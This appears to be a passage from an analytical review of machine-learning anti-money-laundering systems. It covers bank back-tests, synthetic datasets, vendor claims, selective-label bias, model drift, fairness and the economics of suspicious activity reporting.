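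The models used only summaries of each customer's card, cash, wire and international payments, and the researchers did not tune them, so a bank could probably do better. Still, the near tie suggests that the choice of algorithm matters less than the information a bank gives it. The study does not estimate how many alerts a bank would avoid.

### Tests on invented payments

Banks cannot publish their customers' transactions, so most academic work relies on synthetic data. The Spar Nord researchers fitted a statistical model to the 20,000 real alerts and used it to generate 20,000 artificial ones, with over 16 million transactions. They then trained the same six models on the artificial alerts and tested them on the real ones, which is a direct check on the synthetic data.

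The gradient-boosted trees fell from 75.6 to 63.1 percent, losing about half of their advantage over guessing. Another method, the random forest, fell from 75.0 to 58.9 percent. Real customers like round sums, so real amounts cluster at figures such as 100 or 500 kroner. The generator of the artificial payments largely smoothed out these clusters, which may be part of the reason for the drop.

Jensen and colleagues are more optimistic about their data set than these figures suggest. Among the models trained on artificial alerts, those that did better on artificial test cases also did better on real ones. Artificial data may therefore help researchers choose between methods, though the models' ranking changed somewhat when they were trained on real alerts.

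Spar Nord's artificial data is modelled on real alerts, while the most widely used artificial sets rely more on assumptions. IBM's researchers tried to reproduce placement, layering and integration as a set of known patterns, which they planted among ordinary payments. Tariq and Hassani tested their program, which follows money from account to account, on six versions of the IBM data. They report its F1 score, which combines yield and recall and reaches 100 only if both are perfect.

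Tariq and Hassani's model scored between 78 and 81 on the three versions where about one payment in a thousand was laundering. On the three where the rate was about one in two thousand, the model scored between 38 and 48 and found less than a third of the laundering. A bank does not know what share of its payments are laundering, so it cannot tell which of these results to expect.

Their results also seem to depend heavily on the planted patterns. Given only the basic details of each payment, the model scored 48 on one of the smaller versions and zero on another. With measurements of the surrounding network, it scored about 79 and 43. One would expect this gain if the laundering in the data consists largely of network shapes that the researchers put there. Real launderers may use other shapes, or route the money through a second bank where the first cannot follow it. Tariq and Hassani's one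 real data set records phishing on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, a different crime on a public ledger.

A recent result on SAML-D, another popular synthetic dataset, is much less favourable. The Rwandan mobile-money study, in which the classifier with the very strict threshold missed nearly all the laundering, used the same data. Nahimana and Gaba trained on the earliest payments and tested on the latest, as a bank would have to. Their gradient-boosted trees scored 79 percent on the measure used at Spar Nord, but a model with that respectable score can still raise many false alarms when only about one payment in 840 is laundering.

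For comparison, a simple set of rules flagged unusually large payments and payments between banks in different countries. The rules caught 525 laundering payments and raised 151,939 false alerts. The model raised only 8 false alerts but caught only 64 laundering payments, so comparing false alerts alone is misleading.

A comparison at similar recall is fairer. The top 5 percent of the model's ranking, about 71,000 payments, contained 34 percent of the laundering, while the rules flagged about 152,000 payments to catch 31 percent. The model therefore caught slightly more laundering with fewer than half the alerts, but fewer than one in a hundred of its alerts would have been right. The rules were also the researchers' own, far cruder than a set that a bank has adjusted over many years. Nahimana and Gaba warn that none of their figures represent performance on real payments.

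Simulated data can also have an unrealistic mix of crimes. *AMLNet* (2025) describes a simulator based on Australian rules. Layering made up 78.5 percent of its 1,745 suspicious transactions, slightly above the 15 to 75 percent the paper expected from Australian reports. Even a result within so wide a range would be little evidence that the simulator is realistic, and a model trained on this data would learn mainly to find layering.

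### Percentages from banks and vendors

The best-known live system is Dynamic Risk Assessment, which HSBC developed with Google. HSBC claims in *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* that it now finds two to four times more financial crime than before, with 60 percent fewer false positive cases. If both figures are right, a bank where 4 alerts in 100 are true would see its 96 false alerts fall to about 38 and its 4 true ones rise to between 8 and 16. The share of alerts that are true would rise from 4 percent to between 17 and 29 percent.

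HSBC does not say which countries or years it compared, or what counts as finding financial crime. O'Donogue (2025), in *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system*, quotes Nish Ranatunga, the bank's head of financial crime risk models, who told a conference that HSBC was finding more than twice as many suspicious activity reports as under its rules. The bank decides when to file a report, so a doubling could mean better detection, more fraud or a greater willingness to report.

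Other accounts add little. *HSBC* (Katkov, 2023), a profile by the consultancy Celent, reports that the system went live in Britain in the second half of 2021, and in Mexico and Singapore a year later. Katkov reports significantly fewer alerts, more of which lead to reports, but gives no numbers. According to the profile, HSBC also tests the system in each new country and requires it to outperform the old one before launch. The test results would be much better evidence than the headline percentages if the bank published them.

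HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), a set of case studies from Hong Kong's banking supervisor, reports the same 60 percent and two to four times for an unnamed global bank. The bank's system has the same name as HSBC's, so this is presumably the same claim and not a second confirmation. HKMA adds that the bank filed over 137,000 suspicious activity reports worldwide in 2025, but gives no earlier figure for comparison. HSBC is evidently satisfied, since in June it announced a wider partnership with Google Cloud that has financial crime among its first three areas of work (HSBC, 2026).

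The other case studies are harder to interpret. A digital bank in Hong Kong cut its monitoring alerts by 25 percent, mainly by using software to compare the photographs that people submit when they open an account. The software looks for a face or background that recurs across supposedly unrelated customers. Alerts therefore fell mainly because the bank rejected money mules' applications, and its monitoring may have been no more accurate than before.

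A large bank with a shell-company problem reports that a learned model moved 42 percent of customers from the medium risk rating its rules had given them to high risk. The bank escalated 70 percent of these customers for investigation and closed the accounts of 40 percent over financial-crime concerns. HKMA does not say how many customers this was or make clear whether the 40 percent is a share of everyone the model re-rated or only of those investigated, in which case the bank closed the accounts of 28 percent of the re-rated customers. The closures reflect the bank's suspicion and may not involve a crime.

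The HKMA published these four cases to encourage other banks to adopt AI, and all of them are successes. They don't show how often such projects disappoint, and a bank that went back to its rule-based system would have little reason to write about it.

Vendors provide even less evidence. FICO, which sells scoring software, claims a 57 percent reduction in false positives at an unnamed global bank based in Asia. Oracle's *Anti–Money Laundering AI Explained* claims up to 40 percent better identification of suspicious activity, a figure it attributes to the consultancy McKinsey. When Google Cloud (2023) launched its product, its evidence was an endorsement from HSBC, which had helped develop the product.

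A reduction in false positives means little unless the vendor also reports recall, the share of launderers the model catches. In the earlier example of a hypothetical bank, the stricter setting on the same model cut false alerts by 90 percent but let three times as many launderers through. A vendor could truthfully advertise the reduction without mentioning the additional missed launderers.

### Sorting alerts and finding new cases

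Most of the back-tests support using a model only to sort the alerts that a bank's rules have raised. They offer less evidence about using a model to raise its own alerts, which can find cases that the rules missed.

HSBC has done both. Ranatunga told the conference that the bank first built a model to score the output of its rules and decide which alerts a person should see, and that many banks are probably still at this stage. HSBC then made the model its main way of detecting crime, which took about five years from inception. HKMA describes a regional bank, apparently OCBC from the label on a diagram, that followed the same order. It first used machine learning to rank its alerts, then added a risk score for each customer, and kept its old monitoring system running alongside. HKMA considers this order vital for smaller banks because they need to control the volume of alerts before attempting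 anything more ambitious.

A model that sorts alerts well may be poor at finding suspicious transactions among ordinary ones. Jullum and colleagues trained one version of their model only on old alerts, leaving out ordinary transactions. It sorted alerts as well as the full version did. But on a test set that mixed alerts with ordinary transactions, an investigator using it would have had to read 45 percent of the set to find 95 percent of the reported transactions, compared with 32 percent using the full version. A bank therefore can't assume that a model trained on its alert files will work well on all its customers.

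The case for searching rests on the belief that rules miss a good deal. FICO and others argue that criminals learn the rules and evade them. One way to do this is smurfing, which means splitting a large sum into small payments to stay below a limit. *Searching for Smurfs* (2025) tested part of the argument on real data and found no sign that launderers knew the thresholds that trigger alerts. A null result from one dataset cannot show that the rules work, but it weakens the argument that criminals already know the limits.

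Anomaly detection, which the Wolfsberg Group recommends for schemes that nobody has yet described, did poorly on SAML-D. With about one alert for every 10,000 payments, fewer than one in a hundred of the isolation forest's alerts were right. A neural network that learns what normal payments look like and flags the rest did better, with 27 percent of its alerts right. Adding these anomaly scores to the supervised model's did not help it find more laundering. SAML-D is a harsh test of anomaly detection because its data is synthetic and contains only schemes that somebody has already thought of. An anecdote from HSBC is more encouraging. According to Katkov, the bank's system detected the misuse of business loans although nobody had designed a model to look for it.

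OCBC's model comes closest to a measured success at finding new cases. Zhang and colleagues say it found mules the rules had missed, and if the two months were comparable it must have, because twice as many were confirmed. They do not report how many of the rules' 129 mules the model also flagged. If it flagged nearly all of them, the bank caught about 140 more mules and missed almost none that the rules would have caught. If it flagged only half, it found about 200 new mules but missed about 65 that the rules would have caught, and the bank would do better to keep both systems running.

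## What the error figures leave out

Zhang and colleagues publish one figure for missed mules at OCBC. With alerts set at a score of 0.8 or more, the model's recall was 81.6 percent, which they interpret as missing roughly one mule in five. But they calculated this only from cases that somebody had reviewed. Analysts see less than 1 percent of the cases that the model scores, so the recall figure excludes any mules among the rest.

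The true recall could be much lower than the reported 81.6 percent. Suppose the test covered the 400 cases that analysts reviewed in December 2025, of which 356 were mules at the reported yield. The model would then have scored about 290 of those mules above the line. Over the same four weeks it also scored roughly 100,000 cases that nobody reviewed. If one in 1,000 of those was a mule, there were 100 more mules and the true recall was 64 percent. If it was one in 200, the true recall was 34 percent. Both shares are invented, but the published results are consistent with either.

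In what statisticians call the selective labels problem, outcomes are known only for the cases that somebody chose to examine. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, hiring, credit and financial auditing. A lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Banks looking for launderers are worse off than lenders, because even a reviewed case usually gives them an investigator's opinion and not an outcome. The Wolfsberg Group defines recall as the share of "all known instances of suspicious activity" that a model identifies, so a kind of laundering that the bank has never noticed does not lower the model's recall.

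In a simulation, it is known which payments are criminal, so the missing labels can be counted. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) tests a detection system on artificial payments, and only 14.5 percent of the criminal ones ever receive a confirmed label. Payments from schemes built to evade detection are labelled about half as often as those from standard schemes. At the 14.5 percent rate, the 44 confirmed cases in the test data would represent about 300 criminal payments. These rates are design choices, not measurements from a real bank. But they show how incomplete labels can mislead a bank choosing between two models, because the one better at catching standard schemes will tend to look better overall.

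### How past verdicts shape the next model

Suppose a bank's investigators know student money mules well but have rarely seen laundering through a used-car business, and one of the bank's customers is a car dealer who launders money. Nobody has investigated him, so if he is in the training data at all, he is labelled honest, like the thousands of uninvestigated customers whom OCBC's team added to its sample. The model learns to treat accounts like his as innocent and gives him a low score. Analysts review the customers with the highest scores, most of whom resemble the student mules, and confirm many of them as mules. Those verdicts go into the next round of training, as they do at OCBC, so the new model is trained on more student mules but still no car dealers known to launder money. Yield can rise with every round while the dealer goes undetected.

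Some of the inputs strengthen this effect. OCBC's model counts the police orders a customer has received and the suspicious transaction reports on people connected to them. The DNB model built by Jullum and colleagues used the share of a customer's earlier transactions that had led to an alert, a case or a report. These inputs are sensible because launderers reoffend and work together, but they also make customers more likely to be flagged if they or people connected to them have been scrutinised before. OCBC's analysts told Zhang and colleagues that they can place a flagged customer who has not yet moved much money under observation for a few weeks, and that such accounts often show bad activity in that time. Some unflagged accounts might also have had bad activity that went unnoticed because nobody was watching them.

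Jullum and colleagues accept that their model predicts reports rather than crime. A bank rarely finds out whether a suspect is guilty and is legally required only to report suspicion, so predicting reports is a reasonable aim for a compliance department. But such a model reproduces the investigators' mistakes as well as their good judgments.

The laundering cases used to train a model may be suspected rather than proven. In *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026) trained models on claims at Fremtind, a large Norwegian insurer that settles 99.9 percent of claims without an investigation. Their laundering cases were 148 claims that Fremtind had refused and reported to the authorities between 2020 and 2025. According to public court records, none has led to a prosecution for money laundering, though this does not make the customers innocent. In one case, the electronic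 identity of a damaged sports car matched a vehicle reported stolen abroad. In another, a customer claimed about $90,000 for stolen goods that they seemed unable to afford, and the investigator did not think it necessary to ask for bank statements. Both count as equally certain examples of laundering in the training data.

### Looking for the missed cases

The most direct remedy is to investigate a random sample of the customers the model did not flag. Suppose a bank has 100,000 unflagged customers, investigates 500 of them and finds 2 launderers. At that rate of 0.4 percent, the best estimate is that the bank is missing about 400. Because the sample contains so few launderers, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 50 to about 1,400. If the bank had confirmed 400 launderers among its alerts, its recall could be anywhere from 22 to 89 percent.

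Even if reviewers found no launderers in a sample of 500 files, there could still be about 600 missed cases. If they reviewed 5,000 files and found 20 launderers, the range would narrow to between about 240 and 620. A team that can handle 100 cases a week, like OCBC's, would need almost a year to review that many files and could do nothing else in that time. Reviewers will also find laundering harder to recognise in files that contain no warning signs, and any launderer they fail to recognise makes the estimate too low.

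Banks have long looked for missed cases through below-threshold testing, in which investigators review activity that only just failed to trigger an alert. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank did this from 2007 to 2012, while it capped the number of alerts its system could raise. In November 2011 its staff concluded that an average of 50 percent of the transactions tested over the previous year had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the alert thresholds. The bank stopped the testing instead, because acting on the results would have required more investigators than it wanted to pay for. The caps later led to heavy penalties.

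The case also shows that results from just below the alert threshold are a poor guide to transactions further down. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018) says that between 25 and 80 percent of tested transactions called for a report. When the bank later re-examined six months of activity without the old limits, it generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 reports, about one for every 11 alerts. A 50 percent rate, within the range found in testing, would have predicted more than five times as many reports from those alerts. It makes sense to sample heavily just below the threshold, where most of the missed cases probably are, and lightly further down, then weight the results accordingly.

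A bank that lets a model close alerts can check those closures. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a bank testing a model that automatically closed the lowest-scoring alerts, so ordinary investigators never saw them. A separate team evaluated the closed alerts. This check finds the model's mistakes on alerts that the rules raised, but not the launderers whom the rules missed.

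Police orders and convictions are better labels than analysts' verdicts because they come from outside the bank. A bank can also use police orders to test its model without extra reviews, by counting how many of the customers named in them the model had flagged before the order arrived. OCBC has the orders to do this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a count. Both kinds of label arrive late, are few, and are biased towards crimes whose victims complain. Goldar and colleagues would have had no cases at all if they had insisted on prosecutions for laundering.

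One study addressed the shortage of known laundering cases by adding claims that investigators had suspected of ordinary insurance fraud, which were more than twenty times as common. The test was how much of the known laundering appeared in the top 2 to 6 percent of the model's ranking, where a random order would have put about 4 percent of it. The share was 53 percent for the model trained only on laundering and 65 percent for the model that was also trained on the fraud cases. The insurer already had the labels that produced this gain, but the test, like the training data, included only laundering that somebody had spotted.

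A statistical remedy is to stop treating uninvestigated customers as innocent. *MINT* (2026), a network model, does this with a data set in which only 1,004 of 1.8 million accounts carry a suspicious label. It assumes that some fraction $\pi$ of the unverified accounts is illicit, and counts each of them in training as a suspicious case with weight $\pi$ and as an innocent one with weight $1-\pi$. This stops the model from being too sure that any of them is honest. But nobody knows $\pi$, and the method may change less than it appears to. If $a$ is how common a certain pattern of behaviour is among the labelled cases and $u$ how common it is among the unverified accounts, the best possible score for that pattern is

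$$s = \frac{a + \pi u}{a + u}$$

The score rises with the ratio of $a$ to $u$ whatever the value of $\pi$. With enough data, the assumption therefore raises everyone's score but doesn't change the ranking. An analyst with time for 100 cases would see the same 100, so the car dealer would be no more likely to be investigated. With little data, the assumption may still help the model learn.

Running the old and new systems side by side shows which cases only one of them finds, and can give a rough estimate of how many both miss. Suppose the old system finds 120 launderers, the new one finds 150, and 100 people are on both lists. The new system has found 83 percent of the launderers known to the old one. If it finds 83 percent of all launderers, there are 180 in total, and neither system found 10 of them. The estimate works only if the systems make their mistakes independently. A model trained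 on verdicts about the old system's alerts will tend to overlook the same people, so the number missed by both is probably higher. The bank also has to pay analysts to review both lists.

Feedback from the financial intelligence unit would show a bank which of its reports were useful, and so which labels to trust. Banks get very little of it now, and Goldar and colleagues say that Fremtind, too, made its labels without systematic feedback from the authorities. To provide it, the unit and the police would have to record what became of each report. But this feedback would cover only customers the bank had already reported, so to learn about its misses, the bank would also need to hear about launderers it never reported.

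### After the model goes live

A model can also get worse without anyone changing it. Customers adopt a new payment app or start sending money abroad, and behaviour that used to be rare becomes normal. Launderers change their methods too, sometimes in response to the controls. The Wolfsberg Group's 2024 statement points out that criminals can read the published lists of warning signs and adjust. Its 2025 statement says that any model will deteriorate over time.

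The effect is easy to produce in a simulation. *AMLgentex* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by employees of the Swedish banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank, simulates 16 weeks of payments among 100,000 accounts, 1,850 of them involved in laundering. The launderers used three patterns for the first eight weeks and then switched to new ones. The researchers trained models on the first eight weeks and tested them on eight-week windows that started later and later. Detection got worse as the windows moved away from the training period, recovered somewhat when about half of the window overlapped it, and then fell again. It recovered at that point because the new patterns begin with the same moves as the old ones, such as many accounts paying into one, so a model can still detect the start of a scheme after the rest has changed.

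Real launderers may be harder or easier to track than the simulated ones, which changed their behaviour on a fixed date and did not respond to being caught. The models also had the correct label for every account in the training period, which no bank has. Evidence that real launderers adapt to monitoring is mixed. Some split transactions to stay under reporting limits, known as smurfing, but *Searching for Smurfs* found no sign that launderers knew banks' alert thresholds.

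There is even less evidence from live systems. OCBC retrained its model before each weekly test on data that ended eight weeks earlier, and had used the system for only a month, so its results show how a newly trained model performs. Jullum and colleagues tested their model on the six months after training but give one result for the whole period, so a gradual decline would not be visible. At Fremtind, the best model's capture rate varied between 57 and 74 percent over four successive test periods, even though the researchers retrained it each time. There were only 148 laundering cases in all, so much of that variation could be chance.

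The labels can also change over time. Fremtind's investigators increasingly used the code for "suspected fraud, not enough evidence", and Goldar and colleagues warn that staffing, regulatory pressure and a change of focus can affect the number of cases. A model may then treat whatever was typical of a busy year for investigators as a sign of crime. To reduce this risk, Goldar and colleagues removed some of the legitimate claims from periods with few investigations.

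A bank's usual figures may not show that its model is catching fewer launderers. If half the launderers move to a method that the model doesn't recognise, the alerts on the other half can be as accurate as ever. Yield stays high while the number of confirmed cases falls, and that fall could also mean that there is less crime. Regular random samples from below the alert threshold would show the difference, if they were large enough. In *Automated Transaction Monitoring*, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) asks banks to test their monitoring before and after they introduce it and to aim to review it at least once a year. If a gang can switch methods in a week, a yearly review could miss the change for months.

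### Who gets the false alarms

An overall error rate also hides how the errors are distributed. The hypothetical bank in the first section wrongly flagged 9,990 of its 999,000 honest customers, or 1 percent. If 20,000 of the honest customers had recently arrived from abroad and the model flagged 10 percent of them, they would make up 2 percent of honest customers but 20 percent of the false alarms. The rate for everyone else would be 0.8 percent, and the overall rate would still be 1 percent.

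Multerer and colleagues tried to measure how much a customer's country influences a model. They used about 5 million artificial payments from the IBM data, which contain no customer details, so they assigned each account a country from its bank's name or main currency. They also measured each account's activity by the number and value of its payments. They then trained gradient-boosted trees and two kinds of network model with and without this information.

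To test a model, researchers changed the sender's country to the United States, estimated how the account's activity would have changed as a result, and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. The answer changed for between 0.14 and 0.21 percent of payments. That is similar to the share of payments the boosted trees flagged before the change, which was only around 0.2 percent, judging by their precision and recall.

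With the tree models, payments from the typical country were about 50 percent more likely to be flagged than if they had come from the United States. Nearly all of this gap came from differences in activity, which Multerer and colleagues regard as possibly acceptable. One of the network models relied much more on the country itself. It flagged payments from one country more than five times as often as it would have flagged the same payments from the United States. That country had an unusually high rate of laundering in the artificial data, so the model had learned a real pattern, but an honest customer there would still have come under suspicion because of what other people did.

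That network model had also gained the most from the added information, with its F1 score rising from 20 to 42. Multerer and colleagues see this as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but their other network model scored 58 and depended on the country only slightly, so a bank might get both by choosing a better model. Tests of three models on one artificial data set can't establish either claim, and the country effects aren't evidence about real countries. The study also measures how often each model flags people, but not how often it flags them wrongly, which is what matters to an honest customer.

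Real models use personal characteristics. DNB's model used sex, age group and nationality. At OCBC, the three most influential inputs were the customer's age, the number of accounts they had opened and how recently they had opened the latest one, which together made up 19.5 percent of the total influence of all 280 inputs. Older customers tended to get higher scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older people may be easier to recruit as mules, but the same pattern could appear if the police or the bank had simply looked harder at older people. The OCBC model leaves out sex and ethnicity but includes the customer's country, and Zhang and colleagues say that such inputs need explicit monitoring. They don't give error rates by age or country, which would show whether honest older customers get more than their share of the alerts.

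Labels can also reflect unequal treatment. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of American police, who concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods and so bias crime data against Black citizens. A model trained to predict such labels repeats the bias. Police orders are independent of the bank's analysts, but they still reflect police habits.

How much a false alarm harms the customer depends on what the bank or insurer does next. A report alone may have no visible effect. Jullum and colleagues note that the customer gets no warning and can go on banking as usual until the authorities act. Refusing a payment or closing an account is much more serious. The insurer Fremtind refused all 148 claims it reported, including some where it had closed the fraud investigation for lack of evidence. Tipping-off rules prevent an insurer from refusing a claim on suspicion of laundering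 alone, so Fremtind's formal ground was suspected fraud.

Nahimana and Gaba warn of needless account restrictions and biased targeting of vulnerable customers. For Rwanda's mobile-money services, they recommend that scores never restrict an account automatically, that a person review every decision against a customer, and that providers regularly compare error rates between groups, such as rural and urban users. To make that comparison, providers must also review unflagged customers in every group, because they cannot work out what share of a group's honest customers the model wrongly flags from the flagged customers alone.

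An alert can stay on a customer's record after analysts clear the customer. If a model uses alert history as an input, as DNB's did, a customer whom analysts have cleared twice may score higher the next time than an otherwise identical customer whom the system has never flagged.

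## Whether cheaper reporting produces more needless reports

Economists who attribute over-reporting to penalties expect banks to report even more once language models make the paperwork cheap. Their argument comes from the "crying wolf" model that Takáts published in 2011, which also shows when cheap paperwork would do no harm.

### How fear of fines makes reports useless

The model, which Takáts first set out in a 2006 working paper, involves a single payment that is probably honest. The bank can pay to monitor the payment, which gives it a signal of whether the payment is laundering. The signal is right more often than not. The bank then decides whether to file a report, at some cost. The government cannot see the signal, so it decides how hard to investigate based only on whether the bank filed a report. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, but never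 for reporting an honest payment.

If the fine is very small, the bank doesn't monitor. If it is moderate, the bank monitors and reports only payments that look suspicious, and the government prosecutes the most laundering. If it is very large, the bank reports every payment, because even one that looks legitimate might turn out to be laundering. Reports on every payment don't help the government decide where to look, so it prosecutes no more laundering than if the bank had never monitored. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because the bank has also paid for the monitoring and paperwork.

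The point at which the bank starts to report everything depends on the cost of filing. Take a payment with a good sign, and let $q$ be the chance that it is laundering all the same, $I$ the chance that the government finds out, $F$ the fine and $c$ the cost of filing. Silence costs the bank $qIF$ on average, so it reports even this payment once

$$F > \frac{c}{q\,I}$$

If software halves the cost of filing, the largest fine that doesn't cause excessive reporting also halves, so a fine that used to be sensible may now be too high. Takáts warned in the working paper that new technology would probably make reporting cheaper and could cause excessive reporting. If reporting becomes cheap enough compared with monitoring, no fine works, because any fine large enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report everything.

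Software that detects laundering better has the opposite effect to cheaper reporting. A more accurate sign leaves fewer launderers among the payments that look honest, so the bank risks less by not reporting them. In Takáts's formulas, if laundering is rare, improving the sign's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent roughly doubles the largest harmless fine, which is enough to offset a halving of the filing cost. These figures come from a very simple model and don't describe a real bank. A bank that buys a better detection model and a drafting tool in the same year could end up reporting more or less than before.

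The model also simplifies in ways that exaggerate the damage. Police can search real reports by computer, and supervisors seldom fine a bank for failing to report one customer. Their fines are for weak controls, and are rare but heavy. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists only three civil penalties, totaling over $1.3 billion. A compliance officer can hardly calculate how much one more unreported customer would add to the risk of such a penalty, and may well overestimate it.

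### Filing against clearing

In Takáts's model, staying silent costs nothing unless the government finds laundering. A real analyst who clears a customer usually has to write down why, and that takes time too. A simple rule, offered only as an illustration, includes this cost. The bank files if

$$p > \frac{c-d}{F}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the bank will be punished for its silence and $d$ is the cost of documenting a decision not to file. Takáts cites a FinCEN estimate that a report takes a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours, so $100 is a plausible value for $c$. The other values are invented, with a penalty of $1 million throughout.

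| | Cost of filing | Cost of clearing | Bank files if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any software | $100 | $20 | 0.008% |
| Software halves the cost of filing | $50 | $20 | 0.003% |
| Software halves both costs | $50 | $10 | 0.004% |
| Filing costs half as much, clearing is free | $50 | $0 | 0.005% |
| Clearing is free, filing costs the same as before | $100 | $0 | 0.010% |

Cheaper filing lowers the risk at which the bank reports a customer from 1 in 12,500 to about 1 in 33,000, so it reports people it would previously have cleared. If clearing a customer then costs nothing, the threshold rises again, but not to its original level. Halving both costs still lowers the threshold, because filing costs more to begin with and the same percentage cut saves more dollars on it. Software reduces needless reports only if it saves more money on each customer the bank clears than on each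 customer it reports. A tool that writes only reports encourages the bank to file. One that also writes the closing note, or a model that closes the weakest alerts by itself, encourages it to clear customers.

Small changes in analysts' habits could greatly change the number of reports. At the 2017 ratio of 25 alerts to a report, a bank with 10,000 alerts files 400 reports and closes the other 9,600 alerts. If its analysts lowered their threshold and reported one in 50 of the alerts they now close, the bank would file 192 more reports, an increase of 48 percent.

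Takáts proposes charging banks a fee for each report, which the government could pay back to the industry as a whole. In the illustration, a $50 fee would bring the bar for reporting back up from 0.003 to 0.008 percent. On America's 4.8 million reports a year, it would raise $240 million. But a flat fee would also apply to good reports, and could discourage a small bank from reporting a suspicion that is real but hard to prove.

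The rule treats reporting as pure calculation, but American law requires a bank to report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect a crime, and many investigators presumably just try to apply that test. The rule also leaves out reasons not to report, such as the income from a customer who might leave. Gao, Pacelli and colleagues (2022), in *Dirty Money*, find that American banks under more pressure to make profits are less strict about reporting, and that this attracts criminal customers. In their data, counties where banks face more competition and earn less have more reports. Reports can therefore rise because banks are too lax about crime, as well as because they are too afraid of their supervisors.

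### FinCEN's answers of October 2025

American regulators have tried to make clearing cheaper without new software. On October 9, 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators published answers to four common questions about reporting. FinCEN (2025) says there is "no requirement or expectation" that a bank document a decision not to file, a practice it had encouraged since 2006 but never required. A bank that still wants a record will usually need only a short statement, with more for complicated cases. Banks had long complained about this documentation. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*, a Treasury under-secretary acknowledged in September 2025 that they had faced increasingly onerous demands to justify not filing. In the illustration, making clearing free, with no other change, raises the bar for filing from 0.008 to 0.010 percent.

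Two of the other answers deal with reports that banks file by habit. In 2000 FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and over the years banks came to treat this as a duty to review every reported customer again. A bank following that timetable would file three or four reports on the same customer in the first year, whether or not it had learned anything new. The answers confirm that banks do not have to do a separate review. They also state that cash deposits near the $10,000 reporting limit do not require a report unless the bank has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the limit.

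The answers did not change the law, and banks may be slow to act on them. A bank without written records would have trouble showing examiners that its analysts closed alerts for good reasons. The bank also trains its next model on closed alerts, and if analysts stop recording why they cleared somebody, it loses its best way to find out which of those decisions were wrong.

### What the totals can tell

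The national counts do not yet show whether the answers have had any effect, because the latest full-year total covers the US fiscal year that ended in September, just before FinCEN published them. Reports rose from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 to 4.6 million in 2023, 4.7 million in 2024 and 4.8 million in the latest year. The calendar-year count from Forvis Mazars is lower, at 4.1 million, but grew faster, by 8 percent. The two counts differ so much that only growth within a single series is informative.

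Britain received 866,616 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2025, more than four-fifths of them from banks, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) puts this at 0.6 percent fewer than the year before. *Reach for the SARs*, by Paley, Ullah and Simon, describes an earlier period when the number nearly doubled in four years. In the Netherlands, reports rose from 2.3 million to almost 3.5 million, according to AML Intelligence's *Number of STRs in Netherlands surges in 2024* (2025). Ursino's *That is why civil servants do not report possible offences* gives a record total of 162,000 for Italy in 2025.

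| | Latest period | Reports | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Year to September 2025 | 4.8 million | about +2% |
| United Kingdom | Year to March 2025 | 866,616 | −0.6% |
| Netherlands | 2024 | almost 3.5 million | about +50% |
| Italy | 2025 | 162,000 | +11.5% |

These totals are not comparable between countries. Dutch institutions report "unusual" transactions, and the intelligence unit then decides which of them are suspicious. France has nearly four times as many people as the Netherlands, but *211K Suspicious Transaction Reports Filed In France In 2024* (McLoone, 2025) puts the number of suspicious transaction reports it received that year at only about 211,000. AMLA (2026) says that institutions still report differently from one EU country to another, which makes a European total hard to interpret.

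The trends fit no single explanation. Reports fell slightly in Britain and rose by half in the Netherlands while banks in both countries could buy much the same software. Reports also grew quickly in the United States when analysts wrote every one by hand. Takáts records that banks' yearly filings there rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004.

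The American figures suggest that reports had not increased sharply by September 2025. If there were still 25 alerts for every report, 2 percent growth in reports would mean that analysts were reporting only one in every 1,200 alerts they would previously have closed. Growth of 8 percent, as in the calendar-year figures, would mean one in 300. Better detection could have hidden a larger effect by reducing the number of poor alerts over the same period.

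### How many reports the police use

More reports do harm only if most of the new ones are useless, so it matters how many the police use. The answer depends on whether one measures the share of police cases that use reports or the share of bank reports that the police use.

Bank reports look valuable when judged by how often they are linked to criminal investigations. According to FinCEN's review for 2025, 88.6 percent of the cases that the US tax agency's criminal investigators opened that year had at least one bank report on the main suspect, though this includes routine reports of large cash payments. About one case in ten began with a suspicious activity report. At the FBI, the share of active investigations linked to bank reports ranged from 15 percent for international terrorism to 48 percent for a programme against organised drug crime.

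Suspects in five FBI programmes, including those for complex financial crime and terrorism, appeared in about 20,000 suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, roughly 0.4 percent of all the reports filed that year. The true share of useful reports must be higher, because other agencies use reports too and a report may prove useful years later. Even a low share is compatible with most cases involving a report, because there are millions of reports and few cases.

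Most estimates put the share of reports that are used at about one in 20. The Bank Policy Institute found that police followed up on a median of 4 percent of reports from American banks. *What Suspicious Transaction Reports Actually Capture* (Aziani and Nazzari, 2023) combined several official Italian sources and found that on average one new report in 19 gave relevant information. According to a study that favours wider use of AI, cited by the trade publication FF News, the Dutch financial intelligence unit judged fewer than 3.5 percent of its 2024 reports suspicious, about 5 percent of French reports were actionable, and German police investigated 15 percent of theirs. The similarity is partly accidental, because a police officer ringing the bank, an analyst judging a report suspicious and a detective opening a file are separate events.

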